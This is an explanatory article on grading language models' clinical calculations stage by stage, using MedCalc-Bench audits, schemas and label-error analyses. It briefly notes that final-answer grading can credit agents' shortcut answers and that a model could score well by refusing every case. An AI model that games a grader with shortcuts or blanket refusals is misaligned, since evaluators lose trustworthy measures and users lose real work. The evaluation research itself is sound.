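# Stepwise evaluation of language-model calculations: scoring formula selection, entity extraction and arithmetic separately

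## What a final-answer grade records and what it misses

Stage grading is a way of testing language models on calculations that start from a text, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes. The evaluator separately grades the formula the model used, the values it took from the text, its arithmetic and usually the final answer. Outcome-only grading, which is more common, compares only the final answer with a reference answer (the number the evaluator considers correct). Much of the research on how the two methods differ comes from medicine.

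Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, describe a case in which the two methods disagree. A 57-year-old man with diabetes has a blood sodium of 127 mmol/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL. High glucose draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, so doctors estimate what the sodium would be at a normal glucose level. The question asked for this corrected sodium by an equation that Hillier published in 1999:

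corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

The correct calculation for this patient is 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.25. The model used the wrong coefficient and left out the subtraction of 100, writing 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.43. The case comes from MedCalc-Bench, a public test set that allows a 5% tolerance on such questions. Any answer between 130.39 and 144.11 counts as correct, so 135.43 passes, but the stage grades give a different result.

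| Stage | What the model did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | Used 0.016 for 0.024 and left out the −100 | Incorrect |
| Entity extraction | Took sodium 127 and glucose 527 from the note | Correct |
| Arithmetic | 0.016 × 527 = 8.432; 127 + 8.432 = 135.432 | Correct |
| Final answer | Gave 135.43 where the reference is 137.25 | Incorrect within 0.005; correct within 5% |

The arithmetic is marked correct because the grader checks only the calculations the model wrote down, regardless of which equation they came from. The final answer is marked wrong because Wang and colleagues replaced the 5% tolerance with a much tighter one, which here is 0.005 in either direction after rounding to two decimals.

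Grading the stages separately is still useful with a tighter tolerance. A strict final-answer grade would have caught the mistake for this patient, though without locating it, but it would miss the same mistake for some others. The gap between the right equation and the model's equation is 0.008 × glucose − 2.4, which is zero at a glucose of 300. For a patient with that reading, the wrong equation gives exactly the right answer, so no tolerance, however tight, would expose the error.

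The problem is much worse under the 5% rule. With a sodium of 127, an answer from the wrong equation passes at every glucose level up to nearly 1,270 mg/dL. A model that did no calculation and copied the measured sodium from the note would pass up to about 378 mg/dL. This is because the measured sodium makes up most of the answer. The correction, the only part the model has to calculate, is 10.2 in this case, and the tolerance is 6.9.

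A final-answer grade does catch some formula errors. The Cockcroft-Gault equation for kidney function multiplies the result by 0.85 for women, and a model that omits this factor gives an answer about 18% too high, well outside the tolerance band. How much a final-answer grade misses therefore depends on both the formula and the tolerance.

Wang and colleagues add that an error of two points could mislead treatment with fluids or insulin in a critically ill patient. This is plausible, but they offer no clinical data. A stronger objection is that a model with the wrong equation may use it again on the next patient, and the error could be larger if that patient's glucose is higher.

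### Clinical calculators

The sodium equation is a clinical calculator, a published formula or point score that turns patient data into a number clinicians use in care. Doctors look these up on sites such as MDCalc, enter the patient's values and read off the result. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) points out in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* that no physician memorises the formula for APACHE-II, a score for the severity of illness in intensive care. A language model that answers in one go from the patient's note has to find the formula, extract the values and calculate the result.

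Calculators come in two kinds. An equation-based calculator puts values into a formula. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works through Cockcroft-Gault for an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. For men the equation is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), which gives 53 × 48 ÷ 100.8, or 25.24 mL/min. Even this calculation requires the model to choose which weight to use before doing the arithmetic, because the question asks for an adjusted weight if the patient is above his ideal weight. His ideal weight, calculated from his height, is 59.6 kg, so the adjustment does not apply.

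A rule-based calculator adds points for criteria the patient meets. The HEART score, for example, rates patients with chest pain from 0 to 10. Zhong and colleagues describe a 47-year-old man who gets one point for his age and two for his troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. He has diabetes and high blood pressure, and he takes atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol. The note never states that he has high cholesterol, but the drug implies it. That makes three risk factors, worth two points, for a total of 5. The model missed the inference and counted two risk factors, worth one point, for a total of 4.

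Point scores are whole numbers, so a grader can require an exact match and catch this error. But a model can easily reach a small whole number by accident. If the model had also rated the man's history one step too suspicious, the extra point would have brought the total back to 5, and the grader would have marked the answer correct despite two misreadings.

### MedCalc-Bench

Most work on stage grading in medicine builds on *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 1,047 test cases covering 55 calculators that MDCalc lists as popular. The 36 equation-based calculators need between one and seven inputs, and the 19 rule-based ones need between three and 31. Each case has a patient note, a question, a reference answer and a step-by-step explanation of the answer.

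The notes come from a pool of more than 180,000 public notes, mostly published case reports, with some exam vignettes and notes from earlier research competitions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 picked out notes that suited each calculator, GPT-4 extracted the needed values, and medical professionals checked and corrected them. This yielded at least one usable note for 34 calculators. For the other 21, the team generated 20 notes from templates for each of the ten equation-based calculators, and clinicians wrote 20 for each of the eleven rule-based ones. Code for each calculator then used the values to produce the final answer and explanation.

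A reference answer is only as reliable as the extraction and code behind it, and both have faults. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) treat the labels as fallible estimates in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, and Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the calculator code.

According to Khandekar and colleagues, the model must recall the equation or scoring rule, extract the patient's details from a note, and do the arithmetic. The notes average over 500 words, and the same quantity may appear under different names, such as HbA1c and glycohemoglobin. The model must also count a blood pressure of 160/100 as hypertension even if the note doesn't use that word. These three abilities correspond closely to the stages that Wang and colleagues later graded separately.

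The original grading rules, however, look only at the final answer:

- For equations that produce an ordinary number (laboratory values, physical measurements and drug doses), the answer must lie within 5% of the reference.
- For the three date calculators (due date, date of conception and gestational age), it must match exactly.
- For point scores, it must match exactly.

The dataset lists 607 of its 1,047 cases, including the sodium case, under the 5% rule and the other 440 under exact match.

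In the first results, GPT-4 got 20.8% right when it had to answer with no working and 37.9% when the prompt told it to reason first. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Adding one solved example for the same calculator to that prompt raised its score to 50.9%, the best of any model at the time. Scores are now much higher. On a corrected release of the test, Zhong and colleagues list 86.24% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a Python interpreter and 86.73% for their own tool pipeline, and Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking can reach 95–97% when the prompt supplies the formulas.

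### One mark for different failures

A final-answer grade records only whether the number fell inside the accepted range. The sodium case shows how this can make a model look better than it is. The grade also provides little information about the answers that fail.

Khandekar and colleagues report three of GPT-4's mistakes. The model assigned points incorrectly on the Wells score, which estimates how likely a patient is to have a clot in a deep vein. On a checklist for clots in the lung, it reported no mention of an earlier clot, although the patient's scan showed long-standing ones. On a cholesterol question, it had the right formula and values but calculated 215 − 10 − (385 ÷ 5) as 142 instead of 128.

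All three score zero, but they need different fixes. Supplying the scoring rule would help with the first and a calculator would fix the last, but neither would help with the misread scan. Krohn-Grimberghe argues that taking the wrong laboratory value from a chart shows that a doctor is incompetent, while being unable to recite APACHE-II does not. It is debatable how far this distinction applies to a model that has to work without a reference book, but outcome-only grading hides it by giving both failures the same mark.

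Some answers score zero for reasons that have little to do with calculation, though someone reading only the scores would probably blame bad arithmetic. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models a code interpreter and a simple calculator for MedCalc-Bench, then examined the cases where a model did worse with the tools than without them. GLM 4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, had 219 such cases, 47% of them because the grading program could not find an answer in the expected format. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had only 44, but in 13 of those the tool had returned the correct value and the model submitted a different one.

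Khandekar and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the wrong answers by the earliest mistake in each. This helps explain the failures, but it leaves out responses that were marked correct, including the sodium response. To find errors like the one in that response, someone has to grade the working even when the final answer looks right.

Grading only the final answer can change which model comes out ahead. Scale AI's *CliniCARE-Bench*, a test of AI agents on clinical investigations, grades the investigation as well as the verdict, because a lucky guess would otherwise score as well as careful work. Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the leaders on plain accuracy, but it falls below all but one of the Claude and Codex systems when Scale AI excludes right answers that rest on shortcuts. The task is broader than calculation, so we can infer little about calculation from the size of the drop, but a final-answer grade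 can credit shortcuts there too.

### What the extra grades require

A few lines of code can check a final number, but checking a formula is harder because a correct one may be rearranged, written in words, or given with its constants in other units. Human experts can recognize these versions as equivalent, but they are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Warner and colleagues use such judges for open-ended medical answers for much the same reason, since measures that count shared words tend to fail when two texts express the same meaning in different words.

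Wang and colleagues use a DeepSeek model as the judge and give it a separate prompt for each stage. The formula prompt includes the evaluated model's output and the reference formula, with instructions to ignore the values and any later arithmetic. The prompt for the values includes the reference values, with instructions to convert units before comparing. The arithmetic prompt includes no reference, so that knowing the right answer cannot bias the judge. For each stage, the judge returns "correct" or "incorrect" with a short justification. A response counts as correct overall only if every stage is judged correct.

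Stepwise grading needs more material than final-answer grading. The model has to show its working, and each calculator needs a reference formula. Wang and colleagues built a library of 55. Stepwise grading also requires the correct values for each note. MedCalc-Bench already included these, but many datasets provide only a final answer. The judge is a model that can make mistakes, so its verdicts need checking against human ones.

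GPT-4o's score fell by 19 points when Wang and colleagues applied their grading method, but a lower score is not necessarily more informative. A stage grade is useful if it correctly identifies what went wrong and changes what someone does next, for example by leading them to supply a formula, add a calculator or keep the model away from patients. The open questions are how much stage grades add to a final-answer grade and how much extra work they take.

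## Dividing a calculation into stages

The simplest way to divide a calculation is into two stages. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* describes a clinical score as a set of features read from the record and a fixed rule that combines them. Its example is the LACE score, which estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to hospital soon after discharge. A 72-year-old man stayed four days (4 points), came in as an emergency (3), has a comorbidity index of 2 (2) and had recently visited the emergency department twice (2), for a total of 11. If the total is wrong, someone misread a feature, misapplied the rule, or both.

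This scheme suits a calculator program, which already contains the rule. A language model usually has to supply the rule itself, so most designs add a stage for that.

### How many stages

Wang and colleagues give four separate grades, for the formula, the values, the arithmetic and the final answer. The right formula, values and arithmetic should produce the right answer, but a model can calculate one number and report another, or give the right number in the wrong unit. If the first three grades are "correct" and the last is not, the fault may also lie with the reference answer or the judge, so a person should look at the case.

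*CMedCalc-Bench* (Zhang, Zhu and Wu, 2025), a Chinese test with 1,143 patient cases and 69 calculators, uses a different set of four stages. They are knowledge of the formula or guideline, extraction, unit conversion, and a last stage called calculation or comprehension. Equation-based calculators go through all four, while rule-based ones skip unit conversion. Twelve calculators are of a third kind, which turns a description into a grade. One is the New York Heart Association scale, which runs from I to IV according to how little activity brings on symptoms. For these twelve, Zhang and colleagues grade only knowledge and the final classification.

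The final answer has no separate grade. Scores for the last stage are identical to the models' final-answer accuracy, so they also reflect every error that the earlier stages missed. A low score on the last stage is therefore weak evidence of bad arithmetic.

If an evaluation leaves out a stage, errors from that stage are still counted, but under a different category. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the doctor heard no murmurs over any heart valve, according to the note. GPT-4o replied that the record had no information about murmurs and declined to grade them. This looks like a reading error, but calculators of the third kind have no extraction stage, and Zhang and colleagues list it as a failure of knowledge.

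*CMQCIC-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses only two stages: establishing the clinical facts and applying a rule to them. Its 785 true-or-false questions concern hospital quality indicators. One indicator is whether a patient with a brain haemorrhage left hospital with a better coma or stroke score than on arrival. The model first establishes that the coma score was 13 on admission and 15 at discharge, then applies the rule. There is no formula-selection stage because the prompt supplies the rule.

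| Scheme | What the model receives besides the note | What the evaluator grades |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A question that names the calculator | Formula, values, arithmetic, final answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | The calculator's name | Knowledge, extraction, unit conversion, calculation or comprehension |
| Yu and colleagues | The indicator's rule | Clinical facts, application of the rule |

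Using more stages can locate a fault more precisely, but each stage needs its own reference answer and adds a boundary that graders may disagree about. A separate stage is probably worth having if its failures need a different fix. Wang and colleagues' four grades are a reasonable default by that test, though it is harder to decide where unit conversion belongs.

### Steps that fit in more than one stage

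**Units.** Laboratories report creatinine in either µmol/L or mg/dL, and 1 mg/dL is 88.4 µmol/L. A model that enters 134 µmol/L into an equation as 134 mg/dL uses a value 88 times too high, but it is unclear which stage this error belongs to. Wang and colleagues list it under both extraction and unit conversion in their catalogue of error types. Even with a separate conversion stage, some errors are hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a conversion error in which GPT-4o multiplied 969 by 0.0113 and got 10.90. The conversion factor is right but the product should be 10.95, so this is an arithmetic slip.

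Published prompts also differ in how they handle unit conversion. Krohn-Grimberghe tells the model to extract values in the calculator's own units, which makes conversion part of extraction. Zhong and colleagues have the model keep the note's units where the calculator allows them, and leave conversion to code. The second arrangement is easier to grade because the evaluator can compare the value and unit with the note as written, then check the conversion as a separate step.

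Khandekar and colleagues treat sex and race coefficients as part of the equation, as in the MDRD formula for kidney function, which multiplies by a factor for sex and another for race. Using a coefficient correctly takes three steps: reading the patient's sex or race, knowing the factor and applying it. Wang and colleagues' formula judge accepts any variant in the reference, male or female. Suppose a model writes the male Cockcroft-Gault equation for a woman, records her sex correctly and does the arithmetic correctly. It could pass the first three grades and fail only on the final answer. To prevent this, the evaluator can ask for the equation as it applies to this patient and accept only that version.

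A long note may contain readings of the same quantity from several dates. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit in July 2016 and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later, in August. The model, GLM-4.7, used the July value. It copied the number accurately but wrongly counted the clinic visit as an admission. At the man's weight of 49 kg, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives 60.6 mL/min with the July value and 30.3 with the August value.

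Wang and colleagues count a value from the wrong date as an extraction error, which is fair only if the model could know which date to use. The physicians who recalculated scores for *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* found that questions rarely specify whether to score the patient on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge. Krohn-Grimberghe's fuller prompt instructs the model to use the first emergency or inpatient admission and, if a value is missing there, to take the closest earlier one and note the substitution. A wrong date is plainly an extraction error when the question includes such a rule, but otherwise the grade partly measures whether the model guessed the evaluator's convention.

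### Reading a finding and interpreting it

Some inputs require medical judgement. "Trace ascites" means a small amount of fluid in the abdomen, so a model that records it as "no ascites" has found the right phrase but misinterpreted it. Wang and colleagues classify this error as clinical misinterpretation but have no separate stage for it. The response fails extraction because the recorded value differs from the reference. Khandekar and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues also treat such inferences as extraction.

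HAS-BLED, a score for the risk of major bleeding in patients with an irregular heartbeat, shows how hard the two are to separate. It gives a point for hypertension. One of Zhang and colleagues' cases is a 61-year-old man with "well-controlled hypertension" and a blood pressure of 118/61. GPT-4o gave him no point because his blood pressure was under control. The reference answer gives him one, and Zhang and colleagues classify the response as a comprehension error.

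There are at least two other ways to classify it. The dataset's input for this item is "history of hypertension", and the man has one, so a grader could say that the model extracted the wrong value. But the original HAS-BLED criterion is uncontrolled hypertension, with a systolic pressure above 160, and by that rule the model was right and the reference is wrong. The dataset doesn't make clear which rule applies. Another of its HAS-BLED explanations justifies the point by a systolic pressure above 170, but a third patient gets the point at 164/113.

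A grader cannot tell from the points alone whether the model misread the note or misapplied the criterion. It helps if the model records what the note says separately from whether that meets the criterion. Yu and colleagues partly do this. Their template has separate fields for each fact's evidence and result, and their judge marks whether the fact is faithful to the note and whether its result is correct.

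Yu and colleagues' fact stage includes some interpretation. One question is whether a patient with Parkinson's disease had been screened for anxiety and depression. The note gives results from two depression scales, the HAMD and the Beck Depression Inventory, but the model answered that the record had no clear screening results. Yu and colleagues count this as an error of fact, although the likely cause is that the model didn't connect the scales with the question. A list of accepted scales might have helped, but a better search of the note would not have. For rule-based calculators, it makes sense to grade whether the model found the evidence separately from whether it interpreted the evidence correctly, even if both count towards extraction in the summary.

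### Selection or recall

MedCalc-Bench questions name the calculator, and some give further instructions. The Cockcroft-Gault question, for instance, also says which body weight to use. Because the model mostly doesn't have to choose among several formulas, Khandekar and colleagues' term "recall" describes the first stage more accurately than the usual name, "formula selection".

As an example of selecting the wrong formula, Wang and colleagues cite using Cockcroft-Gault when the patient's condition calls for CKD-EPI, a different kidney equation. That mistake is unlikely when the question names Cockcroft-Gault. The typical failure is an incorrectly recalled formula. When asked to apply Winters' formula, which predicts a patient's carbon dioxide level from bicarbonate, GPT-4o wrote 1.2 × bicarbonate + 15 instead of 1.5 × bicarbonate + 8. For Zhang and colleagues' patient, whose bicarbonate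 was 16.1, the incorrect formula gives 34.3 and the correct one gives 32.2.

Wang and colleagues found that the right formula is easy to retrieve when a question names the calculator. They built a library of 785 formulas and searched it with three embedding models, which match texts by meaning. All three ranked the right formula first at least 96% of the time. In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave the same pipeline questions that described a clinical goal without naming a calculator. It often failed to find the formulas, though those questions also required several calculators at once.

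Even when the question names the calculator, the model may still have to choose the version and the branch for the patient's sex. In open-book prompting, the prompt includes the formula, so the model no longer has to remember it but can still choose the wrong branch. An evaluator should therefore state what the question supplied when reporting a formula score. A high score on questions that name the calculator is weak evidence that a model would choose the right one for a patient.

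### The form of the answer

Grading the stages separately requires finding them in the response. The original MedCalc-Bench prompt asks for two fields, one for all the reasoning and one for the answer. An evaluator can let the model write its reasoning freely, as this prompt does, and have a second model split it into stages afterwards. This works on responses already collected and doesn't change how the model usually answers. But the second model can lose a value or attach it to the wrong quantity, and the error then looks like the first model's. Some responses also show only numbers being multiplied, without ever stating a formula.

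The alternative is a fixed schema, a list of fields that the model must fill in. Wang and colleagues use fields for the formula and the extracted values, each with reasons, followed by the calculation and the answer. The sample below extends their format and uses a case from Zhang and colleagues about a 55-year-old man whose creatinine is given in µmol/L.

```json
{
  "calculator": "Cockcroft-Gault creatinine clearance",
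  "version": "male, actual body weight",
  "formula": "(140 - age) * weight / (72 * creatinine in mg/dL)",
  "values": [
    {"name": "sex", "value": "male", "unit": null,
     "evidence": "55-year-old male", "date": null},
    {"name": "age", "value": 55, "unit": "years",
     "evidence": "55-year-old male", "date": null},
    {"name": "weight", "value": 96, "unit": "kg",
     "evidence": "weight: 96 kg", "date": null},
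    {"name": "creatinine", "value": 417, "unit": "µmol/L",
     "evidence": "Creatinine: 417 µmol/L", "date": null}
  ],
  "conversions": ["417 / 88.4 = 4.72 mg/dL"],
  "working": ["(140 - 55) * 96 = 8160",
              "72 * 4.72 = 339.84",
              "8160 / 339.84 = 24.0"],
  "status": "answered",
  "reason_if_not_answered": null,
  "answer": {"value": 24.0, "unit": "mL/min"}
}
```

For a rule-based calculator, each criterion gets an entry that separates the evidence from the judgement:

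```json
{"criterion": "hypertension",
 "evidence": "well-controlled hypertension (118/61 mmHg)",
 "met": false, "points": 0}
```

The answer comes last because a model writes its response in order and would otherwise commit to a number before doing the working. Krohn-Grimberghe's prompt also requires the answer to come last, but its schema has no field for working, and in a printed example the model put its calculations among the notes on extraction. The same response gave bare numbers where the prompt required a value and a unit.

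Models sometimes break a schema, so a program should check each response before anyone grades it. Zhao and colleagues check that every required value is present, has the right type, belongs to an allowed category and has a suitable unit, and their system sends failures back to the model for correction. In an evaluation, such checks can separate badly formatted answers from wrong ones, but the model should get a second attempt only if the finished product will also allow one.

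The fields in a well-organized schema can still disagree with each other. For example, a model can state the right formula and then calculate with a different one. Wang and colleagues told their human annotators to check both the formula field and the formula the model actually used.

### What a schema may change

A schema can also affect the model's accuracy. Zhong and colleagues give their extraction model a list of the fields that each calculator needs, with allowed units and categories, along with three solved examples. Removing both the list and the examples lowered final accuracy by 7.55 points, to 79.18%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss was due to the list, but a list that asks about diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol would help because it reveals part of the scoring rule. A test of recall should require the model to name the inputs itself, as the sample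 above does.

Yu and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a fixed sequence of facts and rules, both without solved examples. Average accuracy barely changed, from 69.41% to 69.71%, but Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63.05% to 78.34%, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B fell from 73.37% to 67.64%. The fixed sequence also came with clearer, expert-reviewed rules, so the format may not explain all of the gain. In Krohn-Grimberghe's tests, adding a prescribed workflow to a prompt that already contained the formula made little difference. GLM-4.6V rose from 81.5% to 82.0%, and GLM-4.7 fell from 85.5% to 84.0%, a difference of only four cases.

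These results don't provide a general way to correct for the effect of a schema. The practical alternative is to run some of the cases both with the schema and in free text, then compare the final answers. If accuracy differs much, the stage grades, which were measured with the schema, may not apply to a product that lets the model answer freely.

### Unanswerable questions

Some calculation questions have no correct numerical answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* relabelled the MedCalc-Bench test set and found that 66 of the 887 cases with a confident new label (7.4%) were unanswerable. Under the revised grading, a model gets credit for declining to answer these cases.

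A schema should distinguish missing data from data that rule a criterion out. Zhong and colleagues' prompt uses "null" when the note doesn't support a required value and "false" when a yes-or-no criterion is absent. Clinicians often leave out conditions that a patient doesn't have, so if a note never mentions a stroke, the patient usually hasn't had one. But if the note has no creatinine value, Cockcroft-Gault can't be calculated.

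A model may have reason to decline a calculation either because data is missing or because the calculator does not suit the patient. One MedCalc-Bench question applies the sodium correction for high glucose to a patient whose glucose is low. The equation would still produce a number, but it would have no clinical use. The "status" field in the sample could therefore take three values: answered, data missing, and calculator unsuitable.

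The evaluator should also grade the reason for declining. A model that declines because it finds no weight, when the note actually lacks a creatinine value, has misread the note even though it was right to stop. Zhang and colleagues built a set of 400 cases that were uncomputable because of missing or contradictory data, and experts wrote the reason for refusal in each. If the refusal is correct, the evaluator can mark the arithmetic as not applicable. The test also needs plenty of answerable cases, or a model could score well by refusing everything. The prompt also affects how often a model declines. DeepSeek-V3 declined 88% of the uncomputable cases when its worked example was unanswerable, and 64% when the example had an answer.

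### Calculators with several valid versions

A formula can be correct and still differ from the reference. Krohn-Grimberghe found models using one version of a calculator when the benchmark expected another, such as the 2009 CKD-EPI equation instead of the 2021 one. Different versions can give very different results. To compare doses of different opioids, clinicians convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current factor is 4.7. A dose of 80 mg a day therefore converts to 960 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 376 mg under the current factor. Some US states still follow the older schedule.

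Even one equation can have competing conventions for its inputs. The 55-year-old man in the sample weighs 96 kg and is 173 cm tall, which makes him obese. Zhang and colleagues use his actual weight and get 24.0 mL/min. The MedCalc-Bench question would require an adjusted weight, usually the ideal weight plus 40% of the excess. His would be about 79.6 kg, which gives 19.9 mL/min.

The simplest remedy is to name the version in the question, along with any convention about weight or units. An evaluator who wants to see which version a model chooses unprompted can instead store a formula and a final answer for each acceptable version. The model states which version it used, and the evaluator grades its formula and answer against that version. If the evaluator accepted several formulas but stored only one final answer, a model that chose one of the other acceptable versions would be marked right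 on the formula and wrong on the answer because of the same choice.

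## Checking the reference answers

Stage grading uses more reference material than outcome-only grading, so the reference can be wrong in more places. Some of these errors don't change the final answer. In the Cockcroft-Gault case of the 87-year-old man, height only helps decide which weight to use. If the reference listed his height as 168 cm instead of 163, the answer would still be 25.24 mL/min and the outcome grade would not change, but a model that read his height correctly would fail extraction.

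Calculators with more inputs are more likely to have a faulty reference, and one mismatched value is enough to fail the extraction stage. If 2% of reference values were wrong, independently of each other, a calculator with one input would have a faulty reference in 2% of cases, and a calculator with 31 inputs in 47%.

In separate audits of MedCalc-Bench, Wang and colleagues reviewed the cases for errors, Krohn-Grimberghe reviewed the calculator code, and Ye and colleagues worked out the answers again from the notes.

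### Removing faulty cases

Wang and colleagues removed 108 cases from the test set, which has 1,048 cases by their count, one more than the usual figure. They write in the main text that the team checked the data and a board-certified clinician re-examined every questionable item, but in the appendix they describe a double-blind review by two clinicians. The difference matters because a clinician who sees only the questionable items cannot find errors that the team missed.

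| Calculator | Fault | Cases removed |
|---|---|---|
| Due date | Mistyped gestational-age equation | All |
| APACHE II | 4 points for any oxygen gradient above 349 mmHg; the published rule gives 3 points from 350 to 499 and 4 from 500 | All |
| QTc (Bazett), a heart-rhythm interval | Question asks for seconds, labels are in milliseconds | All |
| Caprini, a score for blood-clot risk | A point for every woman; the published rule gives it only for pregnancy and certain other obstetric conditions | All |
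| FeverPAIN, a score for strep throat | Wrong answer | One |
| Various | Reversed limits for negative answers | 46 (the text says 45) |

The limits are reversed for negative answers because the dataset sets the lower limit at 95% of the answer and the upper limit at 105%. For an answer of −2.75, the lower limit is −2.61 and the upper limit is −2.89. No number is both above −2.61 and below −2.89, so every response fails, including the correct one.

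Removing a case is quick, but it makes the test narrower. The cleaned set of 940 cases has none for four of the 55 calculators. Some of the removed cases were easy to repair. An evaluator could swap the reversed limits or divide the QTc labels by 1,000. The APACHE II threshold error affects only patients whose gradient lies between 350 and 499, and changing one line of code would fix it.

### Faults in the calculator code

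Krohn-Grimberghe compared the code for all 55 calculators with the original publications, MDCalc or clinical guidelines, and wrote tests for each calculator. Krohn-Grimberghe used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to help with the analysis, and listed more than 20 faults.

Many of the errors are plain bugs. In the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up a patient's long-term illnesses, the code misspelled a variable as "liver_diease" and so never added the points for liver disease. The code for HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance, multiplied by a conversion factor instead of dividing by it. The Child-Pugh score for liver disease used 548.66 as the molecular weight of bilirubin instead of 584.66. In APACHE II, two parts of the program used different names for the same item, so no patient received points for chronic illness. Wang and colleagues had found a different fault in APACHE II, and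 neither audit reports the fault the other found, so a calculator may still be wrong after one fault is fixed.

Other entries on the list replace one version of a formula with another. Krohn-Grimberghe updated MELD-Na, a liver disease severity score, to MELD 3.0, a later formula that also uses the patient's sex and albumin. Code that correctly calculates MELD-Na has no bug, so if the question still asks for MELD-Na, the update makes a correct reference answer wrong. A stage grader would also check for an albumin value that the model had no reason to extract.

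At least one correction is doubtful. CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, gives a point for high blood urea. Krohn-Grimberghe raised the threshold for blood urea nitrogen from above 19 mg/dL to above 20. The original criterion is a urea above 7 mmol/L, which corresponds to about 19.6 mg/dL of blood urea nitrogen. A patient with a reading of 20 should therefore get the point, but the new code no longer gives it.

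The number of faults is a poor predictor of the number of wrong labels. The misspelling in the Charlson index affects only patients with liver disease, while a wrong constant for men in the CKD-EPI kidney equation can affect every male patient. Krohn-Grimberghe doesn't report how many labels the corrections changed.

### Recomputing the answers

For *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye and colleagues at Stanford began with an automated check. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each note and question, along with the existing label, the values behind it and a description of the calculation. The model could search the web, and it judged each label five times. If at least four of the five runs rejected a label, they flagged the case. They flagged 279 cases (26.6%) across 40 calculators. A physician picked seven of these to review and agreed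 with the model on all seven.

A model that can see an existing answer may be inclined to accept it, so in the second phase Gemini received only the note and the question, with web search and a Python interpreter. It again ran five times per case. Ye and colleagues accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced labels for 887 of the 1,047 cases, and 220 of them differed from the old label by more than 5%. Those 220 cases and the 66 uncomputable ones make up 27.3% of the test set.

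Ye and colleagues call this a minimum because it counts the labels of the 160 unresolved cases as correct. But some of the flags may be wrong. Five runs of one model can repeat the same error, and the close match between 26.6% and 27.3% is weak confirmation because Gemini produced both figures. The 5% rule also flags a one-point difference on most point scores, where even physicians may disagree.

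Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 cases, mostly without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 37 cases (74%) and the old labels in 10 (20%). Ye and colleagues chose cases where the two labels were far apart, so the 20% doesn't estimate the old labels' overall accuracy. The comparison was also lenient, counting a one-point difference on scores below 20 as agreement. Only one physician worked on each case, so the results can't show how often two physicians would differ.

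The physicians disagreed with the new labels in 13 of the 50 cases, so replacing every flagged label automatically would remove many errors and add some. Their answers suggest that the old label was right in about one in five flagged cases. If that held for all 286 flagged cases, about 229 would have wrong labels, or 22% of the test set, excluding any errors among the 160 unresolved cases.

### Label errors by stage

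The people and models that make reference answers go through the same stages as the models that take the test. One case that Ye and colleagues describe is a 58-year-old man with diabetes whose blood was dangerously acidic. The question asks for his anion gap, a figure that helps doctors find the cause of the acidity, corrected for the protein albumin:

corrected anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

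The note gives no albumin value. GPT-4 apparently mistook the man's haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin, although albumin cannot physically be that high. The code then calculated 136 − 101 − 5 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. His uncorrected anion gap is 30, far above normal. The formula and arithmetic behind the label are right, and the only error is in extraction. A model that correctly declines to answer because the albumin value is missing scores zero.

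Similar pairs of errors occur at other stages:

| Stage | Error in a model's response | Error in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | GPT-4o wrote Winters' formula with the wrong coefficients | The Caprini code gave every woman a point |
| Entity extraction | GLM-4.7 used creatinine from an earlier clinic visit | The albumin value was really haemoglobin |
| Units and arithmetic | GPT-4 calculated 215 − 10 − (385 ÷ 5) as 142 | The HOMA-IR code multiplied instead of dividing |
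| Deciding whether to answer | DeepSeek-V3 failed to decline 36% of uncomputable cases under one prompt | The sodium correction for high glucose has a numerical label for a patient with low glucose |

A wrong rule in a calculator can make the reference answer wrong in every case that uses it, whereas a misread value affects only one case. If the reference formula contains the same error, the formula grade measures whether the model repeats that error.

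Wang and colleagues' reference formulas come from their own library, so they can be correct even when the benchmark's code is wrong. In that case, a correct response would pass the checks on formula, values and arithmetic but fail the check on the final answer. An evaluator can search for this pattern after a run to find wrong reference answers.

### What remains in the cleaned set

Wang and colleagues removed 108 cases, and Ye and colleagues flagged 286. Even if all 108 were among the 286, the cleaned set of 940 cases would still contain 178 flagged cases (19%). The overlap is probably smaller, because reversed limits don't make the answer wrong. If 229 labels are wrong, as estimated, at least 121 of them would remain in the cleaned set (13%).

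Wang and colleagues' own work provides a rough check. They drew 50 responses for human annotators, apparently from the cleaned set, and replaced two that had wrong labels. They then discarded four more because of label problems, leaving 46. In total, six of the 52 responses had bad labels, or about 12%. The sample is small and covers only five calculators, but the result is close to the lower estimate.

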